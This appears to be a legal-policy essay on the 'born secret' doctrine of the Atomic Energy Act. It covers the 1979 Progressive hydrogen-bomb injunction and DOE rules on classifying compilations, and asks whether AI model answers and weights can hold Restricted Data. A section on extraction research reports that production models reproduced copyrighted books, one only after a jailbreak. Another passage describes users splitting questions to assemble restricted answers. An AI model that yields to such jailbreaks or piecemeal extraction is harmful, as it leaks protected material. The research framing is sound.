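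Warren did not think the article was a set of instructions. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, and he accepted that a country would need a large industry and many capable scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid mistakes and build the weapon sooner. Only five countries had hydrogen bombs more than a quarter of a century after the first American test, and he took this as a sign that the information was harder to obtain than the magazine claimed. That inference is doubtful, because many countries did not want a hydrogen bomb and others lacked the industry Warren had called essential.

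He also rejected the argument that readers needed the technical portions. He said that the magazine could attack government secrecy without them, and that publishing them would damage its own cause of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

### The "reason to believe" test

The Act forbids disclosing Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. Knoll had sworn that he was "totally convinced" that the article would benefit the country, because it would show that national security depends on informed public debate. Warren did not say that Knoll was lying, but he found, citing his reading of the documents in the case, that the defendants had reason to believe that publication would injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

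Zhang and Henderson, two legal scholars at Princeton, argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that Warren assumed the publisher had the required state of mind once the government had shown that the information could do harm. They think this removed most of the test's content. On that reading, an author who sincerely thinks the material is harmless can still meet the test, and a developer whose model produces a dangerous nuclear answer could be in the same position.

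Another explanation is at least as consistent with the findings. Before the suit, Coleman and Sewell had told the editors that publication would help foreign nations, and Warren noted both conversations. By the time of the hearing, the defendants had received official warnings and read the government's public evidence, so they had reason to believe that harm would follow even if they disagreed. This reading would protect a developer until somebody warned it. Warren did not say which explanation he relied on. He was deciding whether to stop a future publication, and after weeks of litigation the defendants could not claim to be unaware of the government's view. A prosecutor would have to show what a defendant had reason to believe at the time of the disclosure, which is much harder if the disclosure came before any warning.

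Warren also slightly changed the statutory test. The Act requires that the person had reason to believe the data "will be utilized" to cause injury or gain an advantage, which concerns what somebody else will do with it. Warren considered whether publication would injure the country or secure an advantage. This test is easier to satisfy, because publishing a military secret can be called an injury even if nobody ever uses it.

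### How Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers

The magazine's best precedent was the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. His opinion, which Justice Byron White joined, became the usual statement of what the government must show to block publication.

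Warren fairly distinguished the documents in the earlier case, which were historical and between three and twenty years old, from Morland's article, which concerned a current weapon. He also said that the government had given no convincing reason in 1971 why publication would affect national security, apart from embarrassment. That is too simple, because Stewart thought publication would probably harm the national interest but voted against the government because the harm was not certain enough. Warren's summary of the test, "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm", omitted Stewart's word "surely".

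The missing word matters because most of Warren's findings about the article describe possibilities. He found that it "could" help a medium-sized country move faster and "could materially reduce" the time some countries needed. Yet his final finding is that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage", and he does not explain the change from "could" to "will".

Warren thought the most important difference was that Congress had passed a statute on the subject. In 1971 the government had no law authorising it to stop the newspapers, but the Atomic Energy Act forbids disclosing Restricted Data and lets the government ask a court for an injunction. He had no doubt that "communicates, transmits or discloses" covers publishing in a magazine, and he found the Act neither vague nor overbroad as applied to the case.

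Goodale had already argued that the Atomic Energy Act did not cover publication. The Espionage Act uses very similar language, and in 1971 the trial judge in the Pentagon Papers case held that "communicate" in that law did not include "publish", because Congress had used both words elsewhere in the same statute. Goodale thought that the drafters of the Atomic Energy Act had probably copied the earlier law, so the word should mean the same in both, but he admitted that he had not researched the Act's legislative history. Warren dealt with the question in one sentence and did not mention the 1971 ruling. He also concluded that the danger justified an injunction even if Congress had not authorised one.

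### The weight of irreversible harm

Warren's central reason was the "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that. If he wrongly allowed it, he could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could undo. He compared the article to news of troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had given in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) as an example of news a government might stop newspapers from printing.

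His reasoning can be written as a comparison. Let *p* be the probability that publication leads to catastrophe, *H* the harm of that catastrophe and *S* the harm of suppressing the article. A judge who weighs the two possible mistakes in this way should stop publication whenever

*p* × *H* > *S*.

Under Warren's method, if the catastrophe is a million times worse than the suppression, a chance of slightly more than one in a million is enough to justify suppression. The size of the harm can make up for its improbability, so when the harm is the end of human life, almost any nuclear secret would qualify for suppression. Stewart's test requires *p* to be close to certainty however large *H* is.

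The comparison also leaves out several steps between the article and the catastrophe. A country would have to read the article, decide to build the weapon, succeed sooner because of it, and then use the weapon or provoke someone else to use theirs. Warren had evidence about how much time a country might save but much less about the other steps, and the experts disagreed even on the technical questions. He wrote that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions" on the issues. That view is hard to reconcile with a finding that the government met its very heavy burden of proof.

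Warren seems to have been uncomfortable with the result. He noted that, as far as he knew, his order would be the first of its kind against a publication in American history. Before issuing it, he offered to appoint five mediators (two weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair) who would report within ten days. He gave the parties until two o'clock that afternoon to accept. They did not agree, and he granted the injunction. His findings are dated March 28.

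### The reports on the shelf and the Hansen letter

The government's claim to be protecting a secret weakened over the following months. Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a 1956 progress report on weapons development on the publicly accessible shelves of the library at Los Alamos. That report and a similar one from 1958 contained detailed information on hydrogen bombs. The government said it had declassified both by mistake.

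The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. He refused on June 15, holding that a mistaken declassification did not put the reports in the public domain (the ruling is listed in Justia's *1979 Western District of Wisconsin US Federal District Court Case Law*). His refusal is hard to reconcile with his earlier reasoning. In March he had asked whether the concepts could be found in public, and by June anyone could have found them in a library. The magazine appealed and asked the court of appeals and the Supreme Court to expedite the case, but both declined, so the article stayed unpublished over the summer.

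Meanwhile, the dispute was creating new classified information. In April the four Argonne scientists wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that government officials had confirmed in public filings that Morland's account was essentially correct. No outsider could have learned that from published sources. Glenn's subcommittee sent the letter to DOE for comment, and DOE classified it. The Daily Californian, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed the letter in June in defiance of a government order.

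A copy of the scientists' letter reached Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. Hansen had run a contest for amateur hydrogen bomb designs, to be won by the first entrant whose design DOE classified. On August 27 he wrote an 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy to show how much an amateur could work out without having seen Morland's article, and to ask why the government had not prosecuted several prominent scientists who, he claimed, had revealed secrets. At least some of those accusations were mistaken. DOE classified the letter and obtained an order to stop the Daily Californian from printing it. The Chicago Tribune told the government that it intended to publish parts of the letter and challenged officials to stop it. The Madison Press Connection, a small newspaper in The Progressive's home city, printed the letter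 first, on September 16.

The government then dropped its case, saying that the Hansen letter had revealed the information and left nothing to protect. This was a strange reason, since the government had always objected to the accuracy and completeness of Morland's version, and Hansen's design was less accurate. Three appeal judges had heard arguments only a few days before. According to DeVolpi and colleagues, the letter gave the government a way to withdraw while keeping the born-secret reading "undamaged". They were on the other side of the case, but the timing and the government's later conduct support their account. The Progressive complained in *Wrestling with Leviathan* that the Justice Department had asked the court to declare the case moot, meaning that no live dispute remained, and to keep some of the legal documents secret permanently. The magazine opposed this because it wanted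 a ruling.

The Progressive published Morland's article in its November 1979 issue, and a month later he published a correction using information that had come out during the case.

### What remains of the injunction and the opinion

The injunction has no effect today. It was meant to last only until a final decision, and the government gave it up in September 1979. On October 1, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ended the appeals with a one-word entry, "dismissed", in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), without giving reasons or addressing whether Warren was right.

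Appeal courts often set aside a lower court's judgment when a case becomes moot, so that nobody is bound by a decision that could not be reviewed. The published entry records no such order, and Warren's March opinion and June ruling remain in the law reports. This helps explain why descriptions of the March opinion's authority differ. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that the opinion continues to provide precedent for later decisions on classification, while Zhang and Henderson say that it is not binding. A later judge may cite it as persuasive, but no judge has to follow it, because a district court's decision does not bind other courts.

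The ruling is further limited because it was preliminary. The government needed to show only a reasonable likelihood of winning at trial, and Warren concluded that publication "would likely" violate the Act. He quoted the definition of Restricted Data and applied it to Morland without asking whether Congress meant "all data" to include private work. He also did not need to decide whether entirely new information can be born secret, because the government already had the secret Morland worked out. The case is therefore much less relevant to Case D, in which an AI agent finds something that no laboratory knows, than to a model that reconstructs an existing secret from public text.

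No court decided the criminal questions either, including whether a newspaper had committed a crime by printing a letter that DOE had classified. The Justice Department investigated whether government scientists had leaked secrets to the people writing about the bomb, and in September 1980 it announced that it would not prosecute anyone for violating the Act or the court orders in the two newspaper and magazine cases.

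### Critics of the ruling and its best defence

Most of the published criticism concerns either the statute or the evidence. Mary Cheh reads the Act more narrowly, so that it leaves out private work. Courts usually prefer a reading of a statute that avoids a constitutional conflict, if the text allows one. If Cheh was right, Warren could have held that the Act did not cover Morland's work and largely avoided the First Amendment question. He would still have had to address the government's claim that it could stop dangerous publications without a statute, but that claim had failed in 1971.

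DeVolpi and colleagues thought that the government had exaggerated the danger, and that the State Department had strongly influenced its decisions despite having no technical experts. They supported keeping official secrets but saw no security reason for the Act to cover data that people deduce from public information. Their most practical objection was that the lawsuit revealed more than the article would have. They argued that an amateur's speculation had almost no value to a foreign government without official confirmation, because a weapons programme would have no way to tell which parts were right. The government supplied that confirmation by suing. Officials could have reduced the damage by keeping all their statements secret, but the decision to sue would still have shown that the article contained something worth protecting.

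These authors were not neutral. Two of them had commented on Morland's findings during his research, all four had filed statements supporting the defence or the American Civil Liberties Union, and they believed they were among the suspects in the leak investigation. Their account also contains some support for Warren. Four physicists who worked in a nuclear laboratory had found ideas in the draft that were new to them, as one would expect if the article added to the public literature. They answered that they had never tried to design a hydrogen bomb, and that anyone who did would soon have reached the same ideas.

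Morland objected on more basic grounds. He told the court that if his information was not already public, it ought to be, so that ordinary citizens could form opinions about nuclear weapons. He later said the article contributed to the anti-nuclear activism of the following years. If he was right, that would answer Warren's claim that the technical details added nothing to public debate, although the publicity from the lawsuit may have contributed more than the details did. Morland returned to the case in "Born Secret," written for a 2005 symposium in *Cardozo Law Review* (vol. 26, no. 4) to which Kidder also contributed.

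A good defence of Warren starts with what he knew on March 26. Bethe, whose expertise nobody questioned, had told him that the ideas were not public. The reports at Los Alamos had not yet come to light. The magazine was about to go to press, and a court could lift a mistaken order later but could not recall 40,000 copies. Congress had specifically allowed injunctions in this field, and the government wanted to remove only certain technical material, leaving the article's political argument intact. Much of the press initially took a similar view. On March 11 the New York Times called a delay of a week or two tolerable for a monthly magazine, although it turned against the government before the end of the month.

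This defence is convincing for a short delay while a court examines the evidence, but much weaker for an injunction that lasted into September. Once the government's own reports had turned up on an open shelf, Warren had strong evidence that the information was not secret in practice, but he kept the order in place because officials had not meant to release it.

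## Secrets assembled from public sources

In the Progressive case, the government argued that Morland had revealed a secret by combining facts that were mostly public. An AI model trained only on public text, as in Case A, also combines public facts when it answers a question. Whether its answer can be Restricted Data depends on DOE's rules about combining facts and on how publication affects a secret's legal status.

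### Classification by association and by compilation

DOE directed its rules on combining facts at derivative classifiers, the trained government and contractor employees who check documents against DOE's classification guides and mark the secret ones. Under 10 CFR 1045.130(c), they may classify a document because of an association or compilation of facts.

An association is a combination of two or more unclassified facts that together make a classified statement. Suppose a law made it secret that a bakery's best-selling loaf contains rye. A newspaper has reported that the bakery makes only that loaf on Mondays, and the mill that supplies it publishes delivery records showing that it sends only rye flour for Monday's baking. Both facts are public, but a page that puts them together reveals the secret.

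A compilation is a large number of often similar pieces of information whose selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value to justify classification. Suppose two hundred customers have posted remarks online about the loaf's weight, crust and smell. No two of these remarks together reveal the recipe, but a sorted file of all the accurate ones could save a rival baker months of trials.

An association therefore reveals a particular statement that DOE considers secret, whereas a compilation may contain no secret statement. In a compilation, DOE protects the work of gathering and sorting the material. The marking rules reflect this difference. If a classifier marks an associated document paragraph by paragraph, each of the combined facts gets the classification of the whole, so a sentence copied from a newspaper can be marked Secret even though the newspaper is still publicly available.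 Classifiers never mark a compilation paragraph by paragraph, because no single paragraph contains the secret.

The born-secret reading fits associations fairly well. If the presence of rye is already Restricted Data, a page that reveals it contains Restricted Data whether or not anyone has noticed. The reading fits compilations badly, because somebody has to judge how much value the arrangement adds. It is hard to believe that a file of customers' remarks becomes secret, without anyone deciding so, when the hundred-and-fiftieth remark is added. A defender of the doctrine could answer that the law is full of thresholds nobody can locate exactly, such as a reasonable speed, and that drivers still break them. But a compiler has less to go on than a driver, because the driver can see the road and the compiler cannot see DOE's guides.

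The Act does not mention associations or compilations, so DOE's authority over them has to come from the words "all data". Those words cover a compilation if the arrangement of its facts is itself data about weapons or enrichment. Judge Warren accepted something close to this in 1979, when he relied on the Progressive article being more comprehensive than anything in print.

DOE does not seem to have had private authors in mind when it wrote these rules. If no guide covers a compilation, the Director of the Office of Classification may decide to classify it. But only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may classify privately generated information. A company that compiles public facts has generated only their arrangement, but the arrangement is probably all that is left to classify, so the decision probably belongs to one of them. DOE would have a stronger case for classifying an association,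 because one of its guides may already list the combined statement as classified.

### What publication does to a secret

Nuclear information can remain classified after it is published. The Director considers whether information is "so widely known or readily apparent to knowledgeable observers", which weighs against classification but does not rule it out. DOE applies the same criteria when it considers declassifying old information. There is therefore a good case for releasing a secret that has become common knowledge, but an official still has to declassify it.

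Information must also be more than public to meet the criterion. A fact on one neglected web page is public, and a web crawler collecting training text may well pick it up, but hardly anyone knows it. Whether such a fact is "readily apparent" depends on which experts DOE asks, as Postol's disagreement with Bethe over Morland's article showed.

Section 1045.45(c)(5) gives firmer but narrower protection. The Director's power to classify new information in an already declassified subject does not apply "where the information has been widely disseminated in the open literature". This exclusion applies regardless of other considerations. It helps a developer whose model discusses most civilian reactor technology, but not one whose model discusses weapon design or the sensitive parts of enrichment. The provision mentions only the Director, so it is unclear whether it limits the Secretary's power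 over private information.

Leaks have the least effect. They do not automatically declassify information, but under section 1045.60 a senior DOE official will examine whether to declassify it if the disclosure is "sufficiently authoritative or credible". Secrecy protects little once everyone has good grounds to believe the information, so a convincing leak has a better chance of ending secrecy than a vague one.

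The developer in Case A has no easy way to find out whether its public text contains leaked secrets. Section 1045.65 forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the status or accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature, because their comments could do more damage than the publication. The people who could tell the developer which web pages to delete are therefore not allowed to. Part 1045 also requires review of any document that incorporates open literature that is potentially Restricted Data. A reviewer can do that for a report with twenty references, but not for a training set of billions of pages.

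### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the government tested how far a small group could get with public sources. American officials worried about the "Nth country", whichever state would next acquire nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb without using classified information. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a permanent job at the laboratory.

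The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, has posted the surviving records. The physicists had to produce a "credible" design for a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, which the rules did not define. They could use the open literature, the laboratory's computers and other unclassified technical support, but had to avoid any contact with secrets. A committee supervised them but communicated only in writing, because a raised eyebrow from a weapons designer might have told them they were on the right track. The laboratory expected the work to take one year. The physicists finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and staged a hypothetical test on paper in April 1967.

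In December 1967 the State Department notified staff that the three physicists had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design", and Dobson recalled a senior designer, James Frank, saying privately that its explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubted that anyone could conclude so much. Two laboratory scientists who criticised the design wrote that their own calculations, made with codes the physicists did not have, disagreed with the physicists' predictions, and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. DOE has deleted most of the rest of their critique. Wellerstein also noted that "the same order of magnitude" could mean almost anything, and he suspected that the weapon would have produced a few kilotons at most.

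Records that became available after Wellerstein wrote slightly support the optimists. When Frank introduced the physicists' briefings, he listed as unclassified the facts that the experiment used only unclassified sources and that it succeeded. But he may have meant only that the judges found the physicists' design credible. He also told audiences that not just any three physicists could have done it, because the laboratory selected strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American doctoral physicists. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that very able people could get a long way from the public literature of the 1960s, but only weak evidence that designing a working bomb was easy.

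It is more useful for the law of compilation. The physicists held Q clearances, and the National Security Archive describes any design information they produced as "born classified", although it came from open sources. DOE's reviewers later withheld the bibliography as well as the design, even though every publication listed was unclassified when the physicists read it. They probably withheld the list because it would show readers which few works in a very large literature were worth reading. Selection alone can apparently be worth protecting, and a model also selects when it answers a question by picking the relevant papers.

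The experiment did not test DOE's power over private work, because the physicists worked for a government laboratory. It also did not include the people most likely to try the same thing. They would have no committee to certify the result and would have to judge their own design, a task the laboratory's critics thought the three physicists had done badly.

### John Aristotle Phillips's paper

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a third-year student at Princeton, wrote a paper on designing a crude atomic bomb. He wanted to show that any determined student could do it, so that the government would guard nuclear materials better. His adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, told Phillips in advance that he would give him no secrets, and later gave the paper an A. Phillips worked from declassified reports and physics books, but his sources were not quite all public, because he also got information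 by telephoning companies under false pretences.

Dyson later wrote that the design was too sketchy for anyone to say whether it would explode. He was frightened by how quickly a twenty-year-old had compiled the information. Phillips's achievement was finding and choosing sources, not discovering anything.

Many accounts add that the government classified Phillips's paper. Time reported that the sources were all public but "when assembled into one piece became a top-secret document", and Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified it and made it illegal to distribute. If that were true, the paper would be the clearest example of officials classifying a private person's compilation.

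The claim is probably false. Accounts based on Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy say that Dyson took the paper out of circulation himself, and that neither the government nor the FBI ever seized it. Lange, in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column in Princeton's alumni magazine, recalls that Phillips and Dyson gladly took the story to the press to make the point that no secrets were left. Phillips later published a book about the project and publicly listed his sources, and neither fits easily with an official secrecy order.

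Time's report that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap Phillips is also unreliable. According to Strasser's *National Insecurity*, a 1980 article in Harvard's student newspaper, Pakistani diplomatic officials asked Phillips for a copy and he told the Central Intelligence Agency. Lange likewise describes a request that Phillips politely refused.

None of this completely rules out an unpublicised decision by some official, since a paper can be classified without anyone seizing it. But the story could easily have come from the born-secret doctrine. On that reading, if the paper contained Restricted Data, it was classified as Phillips typed it, and a journalist might describe that as something the government did. The mistake shows in the words "top-secret", because even on the widest reading of the Act, information has no level of secrecy until an official assigns one.

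### Repeating, compiling and deriving

A model trained only on public text can produce a nuclear answer in different ways, and the legal position depends on which. The bakery example helps separate them.

| What the model does | Example | Status of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | It gives the newspaper's report on Monday baking | The same as that of the fact it repeats, so a leaked secret is still a secret |
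| Compiles | It sets the baking schedule beside the mill's deliveries, or sorts the customers' remarks | Unclassified unless the combination is itself classified |
| Derives | It calculates the proportion of rye from the deliveries and the number of loaves | New information if nobody has worked it out before, and arguably an existing secret if DOE has |

Repetition is usually the safest, but it can move a developer from Case A to Case B without the developer knowing. If the training text included a web page copied from a leaked document, the cases differ only in whether anyone has recognised the page as a copy.

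Most useful answers from a model are compilations in the ordinary sense. The model selects, arranges and completes information, and DOE lists all three as ways of adding value. That cannot be enough to make an answer secret, or every encyclopedia entry on nuclear physics could be secret too. The answer would have to add something a knowledgeable reader could not easily get from the sources. A summary that mixes correct statements with mistakes adds less than a checked one, because the reader still has to work out which statements are correct.

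A user can ask twenty narrow questions on different days, receive an unclassified answer to each and assemble the answers at home. No single answer is a compilation, and the assembled file exists only on the user's computer, but the company's record of the conversations may contain everything in the file, in order. Section 1045.130(c) applies to "matter", which includes electronic records, so DOE could treat the company's record as a compilation even though neither the model nor any employee wrote one.

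Reasoning from public sources can produce information that none of them contains. Within a year or so of Hiroshima, a group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of them expert in the topics, held seminars on atomic energy. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, they worked from the prewar literature and the government's own published history of the bomb project. They independently arrived at a design idea that the government still considered secret. Officials asked them to leave the idea out of their book, which was published without it in 1948. The omission was nominally voluntary, so nobody had to decide whether the physicists' own deduction belonged to the government.

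A developer could search the training text for a model's statement to tell whether the model had repeated or derived it, but the search would miss paraphrases, translations and tables. If the search found two halves of the statement in different documents, someone would have to decide whether joining them was compiling or reasoning. Human authors also blur this line, but an author like Morland could give a sworn statement about where his ideas came from. A model's account of its own sources would be weak evidence, because models can invent such explanations.

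### Whether cheap synthesis defeats the rules

Classification by compilation has always depended on compiling being slow and difficult. Anyone could have read what Morland or the Livermore physicists read, but few people would spend the months or know what to look for. If a model can do much of that work in minutes, officials cannot review the results, since users produce them in private and in large numbers, and classifying one answer does not stop the next person from getting it by asking the same question.

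Cheap synthesis also weakens the legal case for classification. A compilation can be classified only if arranging the facts adds enough value, and an arrangement that anyone can get for a few cents adds little to the sources. If a popular model gave the answer on request, DOE would struggle to deny that it was "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers". DOE could argue that an unauthorized disclosure does not end secrecy just because it is easy to repeat, but that argument fits a leaked document much better than facts that were never secret separately.

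Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps rely less on restricting information and more on interventions further downstream. The obvious one is guarding fissile material, which no model can supply. The National Security Archive calls access to it the most significant barrier to proliferation. Strasser made a similar argument in 1980, writing that attempts to restrict bomb-building knowledge had failed, since a Princeton student could design a bomb and a journalist could find plans in a library. That overstated the evidence, because nobody had shown that either design would work.

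The counterargument is that the work of assembling public sources was a safeguard, and that the government needs a substitute once that work is no longer required. Even DeVolpi and colleagues, who opposed the order against The Progressive, accept that secrecy can usefully slow the spread of weapons. Models may also make some control easier. The government could never supervise every library reader, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can stop it from assembling certain answers for millions of users at once.

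This reply justifies filtering better than it justifies classification. A company can refuse a request without anyone deciding that the answer would be Restricted Data, much as the Pennsylvania physicists left out part of a chapter. Classification makes the most sense for a compilation that someone with access has checked because, as the Livermore experiment suggests, the hard part for an outsider is knowing whether the result is right. Unchecked answers are less useful, although an able user could test some of them. The case for controlling those answers also depends on few people or models being able to assemble them. Once an open-weight model can do it as well as the filtered ones, a refusal by one company delays a determined user only for as long as it takes to download another model.

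## Whether a model's weights contain Restricted Data

Users see only a model's answers, but the developer holds the weights, and anyone who steals or downloads them can get the same answers without the developer's filters. If the weights contain Restricted Data, the developer possesses it even if nobody has ever asked the model a nuclear question. Part 1045 treats Restricted Data as information and a file as matter that may contain it, so whether the weights are classified matter depends on DOE's definition of that term, which is "anything in physical or electronic form that contains or reveals classified information".

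### What "contains" and "reveals" could mean

Weights are matter on any reading of the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers electronic data "at rest or in transit" and any representation of information, whatever its physical form. Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI, printed the weights of GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, as a book. Nobody could learn anything by reading it. But if GPT-1 had memorised a secret, the book would still represent it, because someone could type the numbers back into a computer and run the model.

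DOE does not define "contains" or "reveals". The ordinary example of matter that contains a secret is a report with the secret written in it. "Reveals" seems to cover objects with nothing written on them, such as a machined part whose secret dimensions anyone could measure. Weights are somewhere between the two. A reader could not recognise a fact in any group of the numbers, but a program that uses them can produce sentences that state facts.

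DOE defines a source document as an existing document whose classified information is "incorporated, paraphrased, restated, or generated in new form" in new matter. This suggests that information stays classified when its form changes. A French translation of a classified report is therefore classified, and so is a compressed copy, although its bytes look nothing like the original. For the same reason, a developer would have a weak argument that weights cannot contain Restricted Data because they are only numbers.

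A better argument for the developer is an analogy to encryption. Agencies may send classified documents over ordinary networks after encrypting them with approved equipment. The encrypted file still contains the document in some sense, but the government allows this because the file reveals nothing without a secret key. Weights are comparable only if nobody can in practice get the information out of them, which is not the case if a well-chosen question is enough to extract it.

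The most sensible test is probably whether someone who has the weights but not the secret could recover the secret with reasonable effort. The person must not have the secret beforehand, because a user who puts it into the question and gets it back has not shown that the weights contain it. Part 1045 does not include this test, and a strict official could say that "contains" has no exception for information that is hard to retrieve. But DOE would then have to treat a file as classified even when no one could show that the secret was in it.

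### Memorised text, stored facts and fresh inference

Most training text leaves no detectable trace in a model's weights. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models repeat more of their training text word for word when the model is larger, when the passage appears more often in the training data, and when the user supplies more of the preceding text.

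A model can also memorise only a limited amount. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight, or roughly 30 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights. A model of that size may train on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is about 60,000 gigabytes of plain text. The weights can hold only a small fraction of this, so a model is not a compressed copy of its training data. However, the estimate came from much smaller models, and it does little to rule out memorisation of a particular secret, because a twenty-page report would take up almost none of the capacity.

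Models can also store a fact without storing any one passage that states it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, trained models on invented biographies. A model that saw each biography in only one wording could memorise the text and still fail completely when asked for the person's birthday or employer, but a model that saw several wordings could answer. A secret that appears in one leaked document may therefore be in the weights even if the model can't give it in answer to a direct question, while a secret discussed on many websites is easier to extract and no longer depends on any single document.

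Finally, a model can derive an answer that its training text never stated. If it does so while answering, by reasoning from textbook physics, it is hard to say that its weights already contained the answer, just as a physics textbook does not contain everything a good reader could deduce from it. If the ability to deduce a secret were enough to make something classified matter, a library open to capable physicists would qualify.

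But inference can also happen during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model further using only the distances between an unnamed city and named cities. When asked, the model could identify the unnamed city as Paris without reasoning through the distances in its answer. The weights therefore encoded a connection that no training document had stated. Such inference was unreliable, especially with smaller models and complicated patterns. But because it can happen, a developer cannot prove that the weights are free of a secret by showing that no training document states it.

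### What researchers have extracted from models

The best measurements of what weights hold come from copyright research, because novels are harmless and researchers can compare a model's output with the printed book. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) split books into short passages. They gave each model 50 tokens from a passage and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, counting the passage as memorised if that probability was above one half.

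This is a demanding standard. For a run of 50 tokens to have a probability of one half, the model must give each correct token an average probability of

0.5^(1/50) ≈ 0.986.

A model could not do that just by being good at English. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, passed the test for 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, but for only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel. Most of the models had memorised little of most books, so the average is almost no guide to whether a model has memorised a particular text.

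A lower probability can still matter. If a model produces a passage with probability *p* on each attempt, a user needs about 1/*p* attempts on average to see it once. At one in a thousand, that would take an afternoon on a rented computer and cost little. The researchers could recognise the right answer because they owned the book, but someone looking for a weapons secret would have about a thousand answers and no original to compare them with. Repetition would offer a clue, since strongly memorised text tends to come out the same way each time.

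Filters reduce extraction but do not reliably prevent it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models from 2025 that were available only through the companies' own services. They asked each model to continue a book from its opening words and then to keep going. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel without a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed a jailbreak, but then reproduced some books almost in full, with a highest score of 95.8%. GPT-4.1 needed many more attempts and stopped after about 4%.

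The 4% measures how much of the book could be extracted through the service, with its safeguards in place. The weights of GPT-4.1 may hold much more of it, and an outsider cannot find out without the weights. Even if a company reports no successful extractions through its website, the model's weights may still contain the text. The experiments also used only famous books, which appear on the internet many times. A classified document would usually be more like *Sandman Slim*, which appears less often.

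### Case B: a leaked document in the training text

In Case B, the copy of the document in the training data plainly contains the secret, and the leak did not declassify it. The weights are a harder problem. A company can delete the copy within minutes of finding it, but by then the weights may have been in use for a year.

Suppose a classified report of twenty pages appeared once on an obscure website, and the company's crawler collected it. Going by the extraction evidence, the weights most likely contain none of it in recoverable form. It would be odd to call the weights classified matter because one of billions of training documents was secret, when nobody can recover that document's contents. Suppose instead that people copied the report to hundreds of websites and argued about it for years. The model may then repeat parts of the report and answer questions about it in other words, and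 the case for calling the weights classified matter is strong.

Only the government could properly test whether a model has memorized the report. Its experts could take a copy of the weights into a secure facility, give the model the first half of each paragraph, and measure how likely it is to produce the second half. The company could run the same test if it had the report, but it should not have the report. A cleared official also may not tell the company whether a suspicious page in its data is genuine. Officials could therefore know that a model contains a secret while the company that built it has no way to learn which one.

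Section 1045.125 requires anyone holding matter that "potentially contains" Restricted Data to protect it at its highest potential classification level until a reviewer has looked at it. Any large model trained on the open internet potentially contains a leaked secret, so on a literal reading, companies would have to guard almost every such model as Secret Restricted Data while they waited for a review that nobody has offered. No official appears to read the section this way, and a court would probably want some specific reason to suspect a model before applying the section to it.

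### Case C: training inside government

In Case C nobody disputes that the training documents are Restricted Data, and the weights would take their status from those documents. DOE's classifiers compare new matter with a classification guide or a marked source document. This works well for a report but badly for weights, because no one can read weights and see which paragraphs of which document they draw on.

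The cautious answer is to treat all weights trained on Restricted Data as Restricted Data, at the highest level found in the training documents. Part 1045 already applies a similar rule temporarily to drafts, which it calls working papers. Staff must date a working paper, mark it with the highest level it might contain and protect it at that level. A classifier must review it once it leaves the group that made it, or after 180 days. Developers save many intermediate versions of the weights during training, and each would fit this rule fairly well until the 180-day review, which would be difficult.

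Section 1045.145 covers output from classified computer systems that is marked as Restricted Data. Staff must have this output reviewed unless a reviewer has already approved it as a final product or it is properly marked as a working paper. The section cites section 1045.30 for the review procedure, but section 1045.30 is a list of definitions, so DOE probably meant section 1045.125. For a chatbot that gives thousands of answers a day, the only realistic option is to mark every answer as a working paper.

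In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the companies would place a copy of a model alongside the data in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with clearances. Officials planned to test the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

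Owning the data does not settle who owns the resulting weights, which combine the company's work with the government's secrets. A company might reasonably want its improved model back. The report's examples were surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which are ordinary classified information, not Restricted Data. Ordinary secrets can be declassified automatically on a set date, but Restricted Data never is, even when it is mixed with other secrets. If the training data included even a few documents on nuclear weapons, the weights would stay classified until someone in DOE decided to release them.

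### Reading a secret and training on it

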